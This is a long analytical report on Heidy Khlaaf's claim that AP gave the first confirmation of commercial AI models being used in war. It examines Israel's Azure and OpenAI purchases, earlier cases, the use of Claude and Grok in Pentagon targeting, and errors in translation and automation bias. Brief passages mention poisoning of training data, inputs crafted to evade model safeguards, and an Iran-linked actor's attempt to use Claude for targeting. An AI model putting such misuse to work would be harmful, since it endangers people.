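# Heidy Khlaaf on "the first confirmation" that commercial AI models are used in warfare

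## The quotation, its author and the background

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a US nonprofit that researches AI policy. In February 2025 she commented on a news investigation into the Israeli military's use of American AI. She said the investigation gave the first confirmation that commercial AI models were being used in warfare, and that the technology industry was helping to make unethical and unlawful warfare possible.

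The Associated Press (AP), a US news agency, published the investigation on 18 February 2025 under a headline that began "As Israel uses US-made AI models in war". Its reporters, Michael Biesecker, Sam Mednick and Garance Burke, had read internal company data and documents and interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Their main finding was that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose steeply after 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. By the time the article appeared, more than 50,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon, according to the health ministries there.

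AP printed two sentences from Khlaaf. In the first, she called the findings "the first confirmation we have gotten" that militaries were "directly" using commercial AI models. In the second, she said the implications were enormous for technology's role in enabling "this type of unethical and unlawful warfare".

The first sentence is a claim about evidence, so an earlier case of an army using a commercial model would refute it only if somebody had already documented that case. Khlaaf did not say who "we" are; it could be AI Now, researchers who study military AI, or the public. In the second sentence, "unlawful" describes the warfare, and the technology companies' part is to enable it. AP quoted no argument from her for either claim.

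AP's reporters themselves made a weaker claim than Khlaaf. They called Israel's recent wars "a leading instance" of the use of US-made commercial models in active warfare, which leaves room for earlier or concurrent cases. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) kept the phrase in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, a shorter version that ran the next day. "First" is Khlaaf's word, so crediting AP with finding the first wartime use of commercial AI attributes to the agency a claim it did not make.

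### Commercial models and military ones

A commercial AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Microsoft's translation service, is one that a company sells to customers in general, so a bank and an army can buy the same one. A military can instead use a model that engineers build to order for it, usually for one job and with data chosen for that job.

Militaries have long used custom-built AI. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), a television interview, Khlaaf dated military AI to the 1960s and said that until a few years ago it meant task-specific models. AP likewise noted that militaries have for years hired private companies to build custom autonomous weapons. Khlaaf thought the confirmed use of off-the-shelf models was new in 2025.

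Khlaaf thinks the difference matters because, as she told PBS, general commercial models are less accurate at military tasks than purpose-built ones, and their supply chain has not been vetted the way militaries vet their other equipment. She does not present the older, purpose-built models as a success, though. One of her examples is a US Air Force targeting model that the service believed was 90% accurate but was only 25% accurate in practice.

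Most of her argument concerns foundation models, a class of commercial model that can do many tasks with text, images or sound. Her examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and its image generator DALL-E. A commercial service that only translates is not general-purpose in this way. AP found that the Israeli military made heavy use of both kinds, including OpenAI's models and tools for transcription and translation.

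Israel's military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which rents out storage, computing power and AI services. Microsoft, long OpenAI's largest investor, offers OpenAI's models there alongside its own tools. A customer subscribes through Microsoft, sends text or audio to a model running in a data centre, and pays Microsoft for what it uses, without needing a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI could therefore tell the Associated Press that it had no partnership with Israel's military, even though the reporters had documents showing that the military bought its models.

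One of the Azure subscriptions that AP saw was named "8200". Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. It intercepts and analyses communications, breaks codes and conducts cyber warfare.

Gospel and Lavender, two other names that come up often in this subject, are targeting systems that the Israeli military built for itself. Gospel, launched in early 2021, sorts through the military's digitised information and suggests targets for strikes. Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. An intelligence officer who had used the systems told AP that the score draws on intercepted phone calls and family ties, such as whether a person's father is a known militant who served time. GZERO Media's *Israel's lethal AI* gives Lavender's error rate as 10% and cites a Guardian report that the program had identified 37,000 potential targets. If that rate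 held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, but told CNN that it was not using AI to identify terrorists.

Neither system is a commercial model. The journalist Yuval Abraham had described Lavender in detail in 2024, so people knew well before AP's investigation that Israel used AI to draw up targets. But this did not confirm whether Israel also used the products that Microsoft and OpenAI sell to the public.

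### Khlaaf's career

Before moving to AI, Khlaaf worked as an engineer on systems whose failure can kill people. Her doctorate, from University College London, was in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a program will behave, for example that it can never enter a dangerous state. She did part of that research with Microsoft Research, according to GitHub's *Leader spotlight* (2019), a profile from her years as a consultant at Adelard. At Adelard, she evaluated software for nuclear power plants, aircraft, medical devices and autonomous vehicles.

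People in her field use "safety" in a narrower sense than most people in AI do. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, define it as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. An engineer has to know what the system is for and how much harm society will tolerate from it, then produce evidence that the system stays below that limit. Their model is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people already accept in daily life. Khlaaf and West argue that nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI and that AI companies have set their own standards instead. Khlaaf and West want foundation models in military systems to meet the same thresholds as other defence equipment. The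 paper came out two months after AP's article, and it explains much of the severity of her comment. By its standard, an army fails if it uses a general-purpose model in or close to targeting without first showing that the model is safe, even if the model then performs well.

AP introduced her as a "former senior safety engineer at OpenAI". AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, the introduction to a podcast interview, similarly describes her as a senior systems safety engineer at the company from late 2020 to mid-2021. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, an article in TIME, calls her a contractor. The dates fit with Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the July 2021 paper that presented OpenAI's programming model Codex. It lists her as an author at Zipline, a drone delivery company, but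 notes that she did the work while at OpenAI. AP's label is therefore fair, though she was there for less than a year and perhaps on contract.

There she applied a method from her old field to a language model. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes hazard analysis as collecting the ways a system could do harm and the conditions that lead to each, then judging how probable and how severe each one is. Engineers know fairly well how the parts of a nuclear plant fail, but they did not know this about Codex, so the team began by testing what the model could do. It coped with instructions that involved two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more, and a single word in the instruction often decided whether the code came out right. Khlaaf later objected to commercial models in war for the same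 reason, since in her view nobody has specified what the model must do there or shown that it does it.

After OpenAI, she directed the AI assurance team at the security firm Trail of Bits. According to her AI Now Institute biography, she led cyber evaluations there for the launch of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Her more recent work at AI Now includes a joint report with the monitoring group Airwars on chained targeting systems, the subject of Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*.

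There is no sign that Khlaaf had inside knowledge of this matter, though readers may assume she did when they see "former OpenAI" beside a statement about OpenAI's models. She had left the company more than two years before the October 2023 attack. Her comment was an expert's interpretation of what AP had found, so its strength depends on AP's documents.

### "Mind the Gap"

Four months before the AP article, Khlaaf had published the argument underlying her comment in *Mind the Gap* (2024), written with Sarah Myers West, a colleague at AI Now, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal. *Mind the Gap* argues that the debate about AI and national security had focused on the wrong danger. Policymakers worried that foundation models might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a risk the three regard as hypothetical. Meanwhile, armies were already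 using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), which means finding people and things and choosing which to strike.

They argue that the fixation had practical effects. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model reached the threshold at the time, so the requirement did not cover the military uses of existing models. They also argue that computing power is not a good measure of danger, since developers can match a large model's abilities with less of it, and a small model tailored to one military task may do that task better than a large general one.

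Khlaaf and colleagues' own concern is personal data. Companies train commercial models on information about ordinary people, scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. The details that help advertisers reach a person also help anyone who wants to watch or target that person. A model retains some of this information, and attackers can extract it from the model's answers without access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Methods for making a model "unlearn" a person's data don't solve the problem, because the update can itself expose the data it was meant to remove. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power or on the release of weights cannot keep commercial models from contributing to surveillance and targeting.

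This part of the paper's argument shows what is possible. The paper cites no army that took a target from a model's training data, and AP's investigation did not find one either. AP described the Israeli military running its own intercepted calls and messages through commercial tools. That supports the paper's broad warning, that commercial models would end up in intelligence and targeting work, more than it supports the particular mechanism.

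The paper's other argument, addressed to militaries, is about security. An adversary can plant false or malicious material on the web pages from which developers collect training data, or craft inputs that get round a model's safeguards. Defence engineers normally insist on traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from, but nobody can supply one for a model that has learned from much of the internet and from the ratings of unknown workers. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". Their main proposal, worded cautiously, is that militaries may have to keep their AI systems apart from commercial foundation models, and developers may have to keep personal data out of those models. They think a foundation model that a military built only for itself would not be enough,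 because it would still make errors and could still leak. Defense One (2024), a news site on military affairs, reported both of the paper's arguments, that bad data could turn innocent civilians into targets and that adversaries could game the tools.

The paper had no example of a war in which all this had happened. Its examples of AI with a death toll are Gospel, Lavender and a third Israeli system, Where's Daddy, and it says twice that these are not foundation models. It treats them as a precedent because they too make error-prone predictions from personal data. Its examples of commercial foundation models are mostly sales pitches. One is a proposal that images from DALL-E could help Pentagon computers to "see" a battlefield. Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, was advertising a platform that would write targeting reports from public sources, and the data company Scale AI had presented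 an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. The authors sometimes write as if such uses were under way, saying for example that models "are being used" to generate targeting reports, but the advertisement is weak evidence for that.

Against this background, "confirmation" had a fairly exact meaning in February 2025. Khlaaf had argued that commercial models were moving into intelligence and targeting, but she could point only to offers and to a different kind of precedent. OpenAI had barred "military and warfare" uses in its terms until 2024, and neither Microsoft nor the Israeli military would discuss the matter with AP's reporters. Now there were internal records of an army at war buying the kind of product she had written about. She understandably took them as confirming her thesis, though anyone with a thesis would naturally be quick to do so.

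Her second sentence makes a stronger claim than the paper did. In October 2024, Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that Gospel and Lavender's reliance on faulty data "could contravene" Israel's obligations under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Speaking to AP, she dropped the "could" and used the word "unlawful" for warfare that she now linked to commercial technology.

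## What was confirmed, and whether it was the first time

By February 2025 the Associated Press could show that the Israeli military had bought commercial AI on a large scale during a war. The AP's sources included six people from the Israeli army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and 14 technology company employees. Most of the army sources spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss sensitive operations, and most of the employees did so because they feared retribution. The usage figures came from internal company records, one of which set out the terms of a contract between Microsoft and Israel's Ministry of Defense.

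### AP's figures

AP's best-known figure is that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been before the week leading up to the Hamas attack. The figure describes consumption, which is how much of a cloud service a customer uses, as metered by the seller.

The military's other use of Microsoft's cloud grew far less. The data it stored on the company's servers doubled, reaching more than 13.6 petabytes in July 2024. (AP's wording doesn't make clear whether the doubling started in October 2023 or in March 2024.) Its use of Microsoft's computing servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. The most likely explanation is that the military was already a big customer for storage and computing when the war began, but had hardly started using AI.

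The three-year contract began in 2021 and was worth $133 million. It made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States. Because the contract started two years before the war, and AP did not report how much of it paid for AI, the total doesn't show how much the wartime increase cost.

Under its agreements with Microsoft, the military held at least 635 subscriptions, listed by division, unit, base or project code word. The names included "8200" and "Mamram", the military's central computing unit. About two weeks after the attack, someone at the base that houses Unit 8200 filed an urgent support request asking Microsoft to postpone planned maintenance outages for the rest of the year, because downtime could have "a direct impact on life-saving systems". Microsoft's support staff answered about 130 direct requests from the military in the first ten months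 of the war, and at least nine Microsoft employees in Israel worked on the military's account. This is good evidence that the military depended on Azure, but weaker evidence about AI models in particular, because an army can depend on Azure for file storage alone.

AP's data did not show which of OpenAI's models the military used.

### The reports of 23 January 2025

Other journalists had already named one of them. Twenty-six days before AP published, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* reported that the army had been buying GPT-4 through Azure since August 2023. The magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, worked with the Hebrew-language site Local Call and the Guardian. Their evidence included commercial records from Israel's Defense Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Some of the documents came from the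 American outlet Drop Site News, which published its own account the same day. The January stories therefore rest largely on one leak, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent investigations would be.

Unlike AP's report, the leaked records broke down AI consumption by product. During the first year of the war, translation made up about half of the average month's consumption and GPT-4 about a quarter. The records also listed a speech-to-text tool and a tool for analysing documents. *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers* (Grim and Ahmed, 2025), the Drop Site News story, put the combined share of translation and OpenAI's models at almost 75%, which matches these figures.

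+972 Magazine reported that the army's monthly consumption of AI services in October 2023 was seven times that of the month before the war, and that by March 2024 it was 64 times as high. GPT-4 consumption had grown twentyfold since the war began. But the army had had access to GPT-4 for only about two months before the attack and was still trying it out. Some of that growth would probably have come without a war, as it did at many companies that bought GPT-4 in 2023.

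About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which are not connected to the internet or public networks. The magazine thought this made it more likely that the army used the tools for combat and intelligence rather than for office work. This inference is reasonable but not strong, since an army may also isolate a personnel database. The reporters also couldn't tell from the records whether GPT-4 ran on any of the isolated systems. Two sources in Unit 8200 gave them better evidence of the army's purpose, confirming that the Military Intelligence Directorate had bought storage and AI services from Azure to gather intelligence.

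It is hard to infer the purpose of the Israeli military's Azure purchases because the units that bought services do different work. They included the air force's Ofek Unit, which manages large databases of potential targets for lethal strikes, and the Military Advocate General's Corps, the army's lawyers. A total for "the Israeli military" combines their purchases.

The ministry also paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support from October 2023 to June 2024. That is more than $500 an hour, for the equivalent of roughly a dozen people working full time. Grim and Ahmed found that further projects worth $30 million were under consideration in 2024, but they could not establish the value of the whole contract.

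### Sixty-four times or two hundred

Both investigations gave a ratio for March 2024, and one is about three times the other. The ratios could still be consistent if the investigations used different prewar baselines. In a hypothetical case where the military consumed 6,400 units of AI services that month, its use would be 64 times a baseline of 100 units and 200 times a baseline of 32.

The baselines seem to differ. +972 Magazine compared March with the month before the war, while AP compared it with a period of unstated length before the week leading up to the attack. If AP's baseline was a short, quiet stretch, its ratio would be higher. The two may also have counted different products, or one may have counted money and the other requests. It is unclear from the published accounts which of these explains the gap.

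The January stories contain a smaller example of the same problem. Grim and Ahmed reported that the military's cloud storage grew by more than 155% between June 2023 and April 2024. +972 Magazine reported that average storage use in the first six months of the war was 60% higher than in the four months before it. Both drew on the leaked documents, and both can be right, because comparing two end points gives a larger number than comparing two averages when use is climbing.

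Neither ratio gives an absolute volume. A trial by one office and an operation involving thousands of soldiers can both grow 64-fold, and no published figure shows how many calls the military translated or how many questions it put to GPT-4. In May 2025, Fortune ran an AP story repeating that military use of commercial AI had gone up nearly 200 times. That increase is good evidence of a sudden change in the army's habits, but a ratio doesn't show what the army did with the tools.

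### Earlier cases

Whether Khlaaf was right to say "first" depends on what "commercial AI models" means. The phrase could cover any AI product on general sale, including one that only recognises faces, or just general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which were the main subject of "Mind the Gap".

The broad claim was almost three years out of date. On 13 March 2022 the news agency Reuters reported that Ukraine's defence ministry had begun using face recognition from Clearview AI, an American company whose main customers are police forces. The source was Clearview's chief executive, who had an obvious interest in the publicity. But ten days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told Reuters that his country was using the software to find the social media accounts of dead Russian soldiers and inform their families. A government at war had confirmed on the record that it used a commercial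 AI product, though not for combat.

Primer, the contractor whose advertisement Khlaaf had cited in "Mind the Gap", is a closer match to what Israel bought. In April 2022, Wired reported that the company had adapted its commercial transcription and translation tools to process intercepted Russian radio traffic from Ukraine and pick out statements that mattered on the battlefield. Primer's engineers retrained some of the models to recognise slang for vehicles and weapons, so the product differed somewhat from the one on general sale. Still, much of Israel's consumption two years later was for the same kind of work, turning intercepted speech into readable text.

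The clearest counterexample comes from the same army in the same war. In March 2024, eleven months before AP's report, The New York Times reported that Israeli military intelligence, including Unit 8200, was running a face recognition programme in Gaza. The core technology came from Corsight, a private Israeli company, and officers supplemented it with Google Photos, a commercial consumer app. They uploaded pictures of known people and used the app's search function to look for matches. Google responded that Photos is a free product that does not supply the identities of unknown people.

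Project Maven, the US military's AI-assisted targeting programme, does not disprove either version of Khlaaf's claim. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven's image recognition had helped American forces find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. A named official, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed it. But companies had built the AI for the Pentagon, so it was not commercial in the sense that matters to Khlaaf. The strikes would disprove only the much looser claim that no company's AI had yet helped to choose targets.

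The Israeli army had also given its own public account of using commercial AI in an ongoing war. In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the commander of the army's Mamram unit, told a conference near Tel Aviv that the ground invasion of Gaza had overwhelmed the army's own systems, so it had gone "outside, to the civilian world". According to +972 Magazine, which first revealed the talk, she credited the "crazy wealth of services, big data, and AI" that cloud companies offered, with the logos of Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services on the screen behind her. She did not name a model in the quoted remarks.

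None of these cases involves a documented general-purpose model, so none of them contradicts the narrow claim. The January reporting on GPT-4 does, at least going by publication dates. In Khlaaf's defense, AP did not report when it interviewed her, and investigations of this size take months, so she may have spoken before 23 January and been right at the time. AP also conducted its own interviews, so it did confirm the earlier reporting in the ordinary sense of the word. It is hard to judge how independent that confirmation was, because the two sets of documents may overlap. AP found the ministry classed as an "S500" client, and Grim and Ahmed placed it among Microsoft's top 500 customers.

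AP added to the January reports by giving the contract's value, which Grim and Ahmed could not find, and the number of subscriptions. More importantly, it had an intelligence officer's account of how soldiers cross-checked material from Azure against the army's own targeting systems. That account is more relevant to Khlaaf's word "directly" than to "first". The January reports remain the better source on which OpenAI model the army bought. In its May 2025 story, AP claimed only to have revealed "previously unreported details" of Microsoft's partnership with the ministry.

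That May story covered an unsigned Microsoft blog post that appeared to be the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. Khlaaf's "first confirmation" came three months earlier, before Microsoft had confirmed anything, and was based on leaked records and mostly anonymous sources.

### Later wars

On 13 February 2026, about a year after Khlaaf's comment, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that US forces had used Claude, a general-purpose model made by the American company Anthropic, in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The military had access to Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a data company whose platforms the Pentagon uses widely. The Journal cited people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and neither the Pentagon nor the companies responded at once, so the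 account relies on anonymous sources, as much of AP's did.

The evidence from Iran is stronger. The United States and Israel began striking the country on 28 February 2026. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that US Central Command had used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Claude worked inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that had by then grown well beyond image recognition. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a talk in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield.

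The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, gives a figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. The Arms Control Association gives more than 13,000 for the first 38 days. Like the ratios for Israel, these figures cover the whole campaign and do not show Claude's share in it. Maven had helped to find targets before it included any chatbot, and nobody has published a count of the targets that Claude proposed.

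The Iran war case includes an admission by the government that used the model, which AP's story lacked. In March 2026 Washington had to acknowledge that its forces were still using Claude in the war, according to an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News. It had already ended its contracts with Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised in classified settings, which helps to explain why the Pentagon could not drop it immediately.

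Another admission came in June 2026, in a lawsuit over gas turbines. The US Justice Department was defending a data centre owned by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a claim under the Clean Air Act. It submitted sworn testimony from Stanley that xAI's model Grok was in use within Project Maven, and that Maven had enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. The Hürriyet Daily News headline said Grok was used in the strikes themselves, but the passages quoted in the story do not quite establish that. If the 96 hours were the opening days of the war, Claude is more likely to have been the model used, since the Pentagon turned to xAI and other competitors only after breaking with Anthropic. The government also had reason to stress Grok's importance, because it was arguing that the data centre's power supply was a matter of national security. Even so, a named official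 told a court under oath that a chatbot company's model was part of a targeting system, and AP had no comparable statement in 2025.

Stanley called the product the "Grok Gov Model", and by September 2026 the Pentagon was deploying "military-tuned" versions of leading models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Such versions blur the line between commercial and military AI. They are built on models meant for general use, so the objections in "Mind the Gap" about personal data and unvetted supply chains still apply, but a commercial customer such as a bank can no longer buy exactly the same product. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a South Korean news story that relays the BBC, the Pentagon had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August. It missed that date because Claude was built into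 several systems, but it had stopped using the products by early October.

CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reported that an adversary linked to Iran, the other side in the war, had also used Claude to try to target American naval forces. The only source is Anthropic, whose *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attempt, which Anthropic discovered and stopped, fell far short of Claude's role in Maven. But it is a purer case of commercial AI in war than the Pentagon's use, because no army had to arrange it through a contractor or a classified network.

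## How the models were used, and whether the use was direct

The Associated Press learned what the Israeli military did with commercial AI mainly from an intelligence officer who works with the systems. He said that Azure handles the middle of a process that begins with an intercepted message and can end with an air strike, and that the military's own systems and personnel handle the rest.

### From intercept to strike

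The military gathers phone calls, texts and audio messages through mass surveillance. It compiles them on Azure, where software transcribes the speech and translates the text. Analysts then search the results. The officer said he relied on Azure to search very large collections of text quickly for terms and patterns, such as a conversation between two people in a 50-page document. Azure can also find passages in which people give each other directions, and the military compares these with its own AI systems to pinpoint locations.

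The comparison works in both directions, so an analyst can presumably also start with a name from a targeting system and look for it in the intercepts. The military says that when a target emerges, analysts independently examine it with high-ranking officers and weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians.

| Step | Whose tool | AP's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting calls and messages | The military's; AP did not describe the equipment | The officer's account |
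| Transcribing and translating them | Commercial (Azure) | The officer's account, and Microsoft data showing heavy use of such tools |
| Searching the text | Commercial (Azure) | The officer's account of his own work |
| Cross-checking with targeting systems | The military's, using text from Azure | The officer's account |
| Deciding on a strike | Officers decide | Statements by the military and by soldiers |

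The evidence is strongest for transcription and translation, because the officer's account and Microsoft's records agree on those uses. AP reported no document that traced a single call through to a strike. It is also unclear what OpenAI's models did. The January reports named GPT-4, which can translate, summarise and search text, but the officer did not distinguish its use from that of Microsoft's own tools.

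AP also raised the danger of invented text. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, can produce sentences nobody spoke, including violent rhetoric. An invented threat in a phone call transcript could matter here. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School speaking for himself, asked whether anyone should base such decisions on "things that the model could be making up". But there is no evidence that Whisper was among the OpenAI models the military used.

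### The mistakes an officer caught

An intelligence officer told AP about two mistakes that could have led the military to treat civilians as militants. In one, machine translation software chose the wrong meaning of an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The officer said this could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists. The person verifying the translation missed the error at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it.

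The other mistake came from bad data. Several people's profiles had an Excel spreadsheet attached, titled "finals" in Arabic, which listed at least 1,000 students taking exams in one area of Gaza. The system misidentified the students as potential militants. The officer said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in the files, and that he caught this mistake too. AP did not explain why the system flagged the list, and nothing in its account suggests that a commercial model was at fault.

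So only the "payment" case is relevant to commercial AI. Even in that case, AP did not name the software, though it was probably Azure, which the military used to translate its intercepts.

The Israeli military told AP that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated phone conversation, or other intelligence, that it uses to identify a target. This is a sensible rule, but in the "payment" case somebody checked the translation and the check failed. Officers can also work without looking at the words, because a person's profile shows when an intercepted call took place and who was on it, while listening to the audio or reading the translated transcript takes an extra step. The officer worried that colleagues, some of them under 20, would jump to conclusions under pressure to find targets quickly.

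Two mistakes that somebody caught are not enough to calculate an error rate. AP described only one targeting mistake based on a bad translation, but the officer said he had seen "mistakes" of this kind, which suggests there were others.

### The strike in Lebanon

AP's main example of the harm AI does to people is an air strike in southern Lebanon in November 2023. Hoda Hijazi was fleeing clashes near the border with her mother and her three daughters, Rimas, 14, Taline, 12, and Liane, 10. The strike hit their car and killed the girls and their grandmother. Hijazi's uncle, who was driving alongside them, pulled her out of the wreck.

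The family says Israeli drones should have seen the women and children. The adults had sent the girls outside to play before the journey, hoping the drones would pick up that there were children in the group. A shop's security camera filmed the mother and one of the girls loading water into the car shortly before the strike. The next day the Israeli military released video of the strike and said its jets had hit "just over 450 Hamas targets". AP matched the road in that video to satellite images of where the girls died.

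An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that AI had helped to pinpoint all targets in the previous three years. In this case, he said, it had probably pinpointed a residence, and other intelligence could have placed a person there. At some point the car left the residence, and people in the target room would have decided to strike. He thought the error could have happened at any stage. Faulty information might have flagged the wrong residence, or the military might have hit the wrong vehicle. A second source confirmed in a message that the strike was a mistake but did not elaborate.

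A military spokesperson denied that the military used AI systems during the strike itself, but would not say whether AI had helped to select the target or whether the target was wrong. The military said officials had examined the incident and expressed "sorrow for the outcome".

This does not show that a commercial model caused the deaths. The officer was describing what had probably happened, and the AI he thought had pinpointed a residence sounds like one of the military's own targeting systems. Nobody mentioned Azure, OpenAI or a translated call. Software from Azure may have processed some of the intelligence behind the strike, but AP had no evidence that it did. The military's denial doesn't rule that out, because it covers only the strike and not the work that led up to it.

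Outsiders may be unable to resolve cases like this. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reported that a US military spokesperson said the force had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific air strikes. If an army has no record of whether it used AI in a strike, journalists can hardly trace a death to one product among many.

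### Two meanings of "directly"

Khlaaf's word "directly" can mean either that a model's output contributes to the work that produces targets or that the model selects the target. AP's evidence supports her claim in the first sense. Analysts compared text from Azure with the military's targeting systems, and the "payment" error was dangerous only because a translation could affect who went onto a list. AP had no evidence of a commercial model selecting a target. The military itself built Gospel and Lavender, the systems that proposed targets.

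The pro-Israel blog Elder of Ziyon (2025), in *AP uses heavy deception to imply*, objected to the word "direct" nine days after AP's article came out. It argued that translation, transcription and searching through data are not direct use in war, and that Israel would not use commercial software for actual warfare because the requirements there are far stricter. It also accused AP of implying that Israel's AI systems are autonomous weapons, because AP's article mentions custom-built autonomous weapons and then begins the next sentence with "However, Israel's recent wars".

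A hasty reader could get that impression, although AP was contrasting made-to-order products with commercial ones and reported that the military insists on several layers of human review. The blog is also right that nobody showed a commercial model choosing whom to kill. Its argument about requirements is weaker, because it assumes that no army would use software that wasn't built to military standards, when Khlaaf's complaint is that armies are using such software.

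Requiring the model to select the target is also a very strict test of direct use. Tal Mimran, who served for ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli military, told SIGNAL Media that even Gospel is "a decision-support tool for commanders who may choose to disregard the recommendations". If a system is used directly only when it makes the final choice, then Israel wasn't using Gospel directly either, though few people would say that about a system that proposes targets for air strikes.

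Elder of Ziyon made the better point that AP did not compare the mistakes people make with AI to those they make without it. Human translators confuse words too, and neither AP nor the military gave an error rate for either method, so it is unclear whether commercial translation software made the average translation better or worse. But software can translate calls that no human translator would have had time for, so the total number of mistakes could rise even if the error rate fell.

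The blog added that human oversight had found the errors AP described. That is true, though in the "payment" case it took some luck.

### Khlaaf's chain of algorithms

Khlaaf in effect replied to this objection in her 2026 work. In her August interview with Democracy Now!, she described military AI as a series of algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed into one another, rather than a single killer robot. She called the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial" in practice, because a person who approves the output without scrutiny adds little.

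The interview was about a project she had worked on with Airwars. AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026), published on 28 July, describes it as a visual project by AI experts, conflict specialists and storytellers. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* divides it into six steps: data collection, surveillance, identification, selection, the strike and the assessment afterwards.

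The project tells an openly fictional story about a man called Christo. An algorithm flags unusual activity at a disused community centre, and the military starts tracking every phone that enters the site. One phone sends a text, and the software translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. Telecoms records link the phone to Christo. Another system scores his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, just high enough to classify him as a member. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes automatically translated social media posts, his contacts and his movements past a military base. The analyst skips part of it and confirms the score.

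The story shows how an error can spread. If three unchecked steps are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 73% of the time. A step that really tests the one before it removes errors. So the strength of Khlaaf's argument depends on whether the cross-checking that AP's officer described is a real test.

Comparing a call with a Lavender score may not catch a mistranslation, because the scores draw partly on intercepted calls. If the score already reflects the same mistranslation, it will match the call and the error will look confirmed. AP did not report whether the military guards against this. Christo's story isn't evidence either way, because its creators chose every failure in it.

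Khlaaf also made AP's "payment" case sound a little worse than it was. She told Democracy Now! that a large language model had mistaken "payment" for "payload" and "added people to a targeting list", before noting that somebody had caught the error. The officer in AP's report described a launcher's grip rather than a payload, and said only that the mistake could have added people. AP did not report that the translation software was a large language model.

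### Do officers accept what the machine recommends?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Khlaaf says people are prone to it and that the time pressure of war makes it worse. Mimran gave AP a similar warning, though he called the problem confirmation bias. He said some people might be lazy, while others might be "afraid to go against the machine" and be wrong.

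Mimran also told AP that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single air strike, whereas with AI the military was approving hundreds a week. He did not say how many people now review strikes, so his figures do not show how long reviewers spend on each one.

Experiments on whether people trust AI too much have had mixed results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, report that people trusted a robot's advice too much when telling enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. But results seem to depend on who takes part. A review of research on AI that explains its recommendations, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts worked on tasks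 from their own field. Several of the nine had hired people online who were paid per task and had little reason to check the machine's answers.

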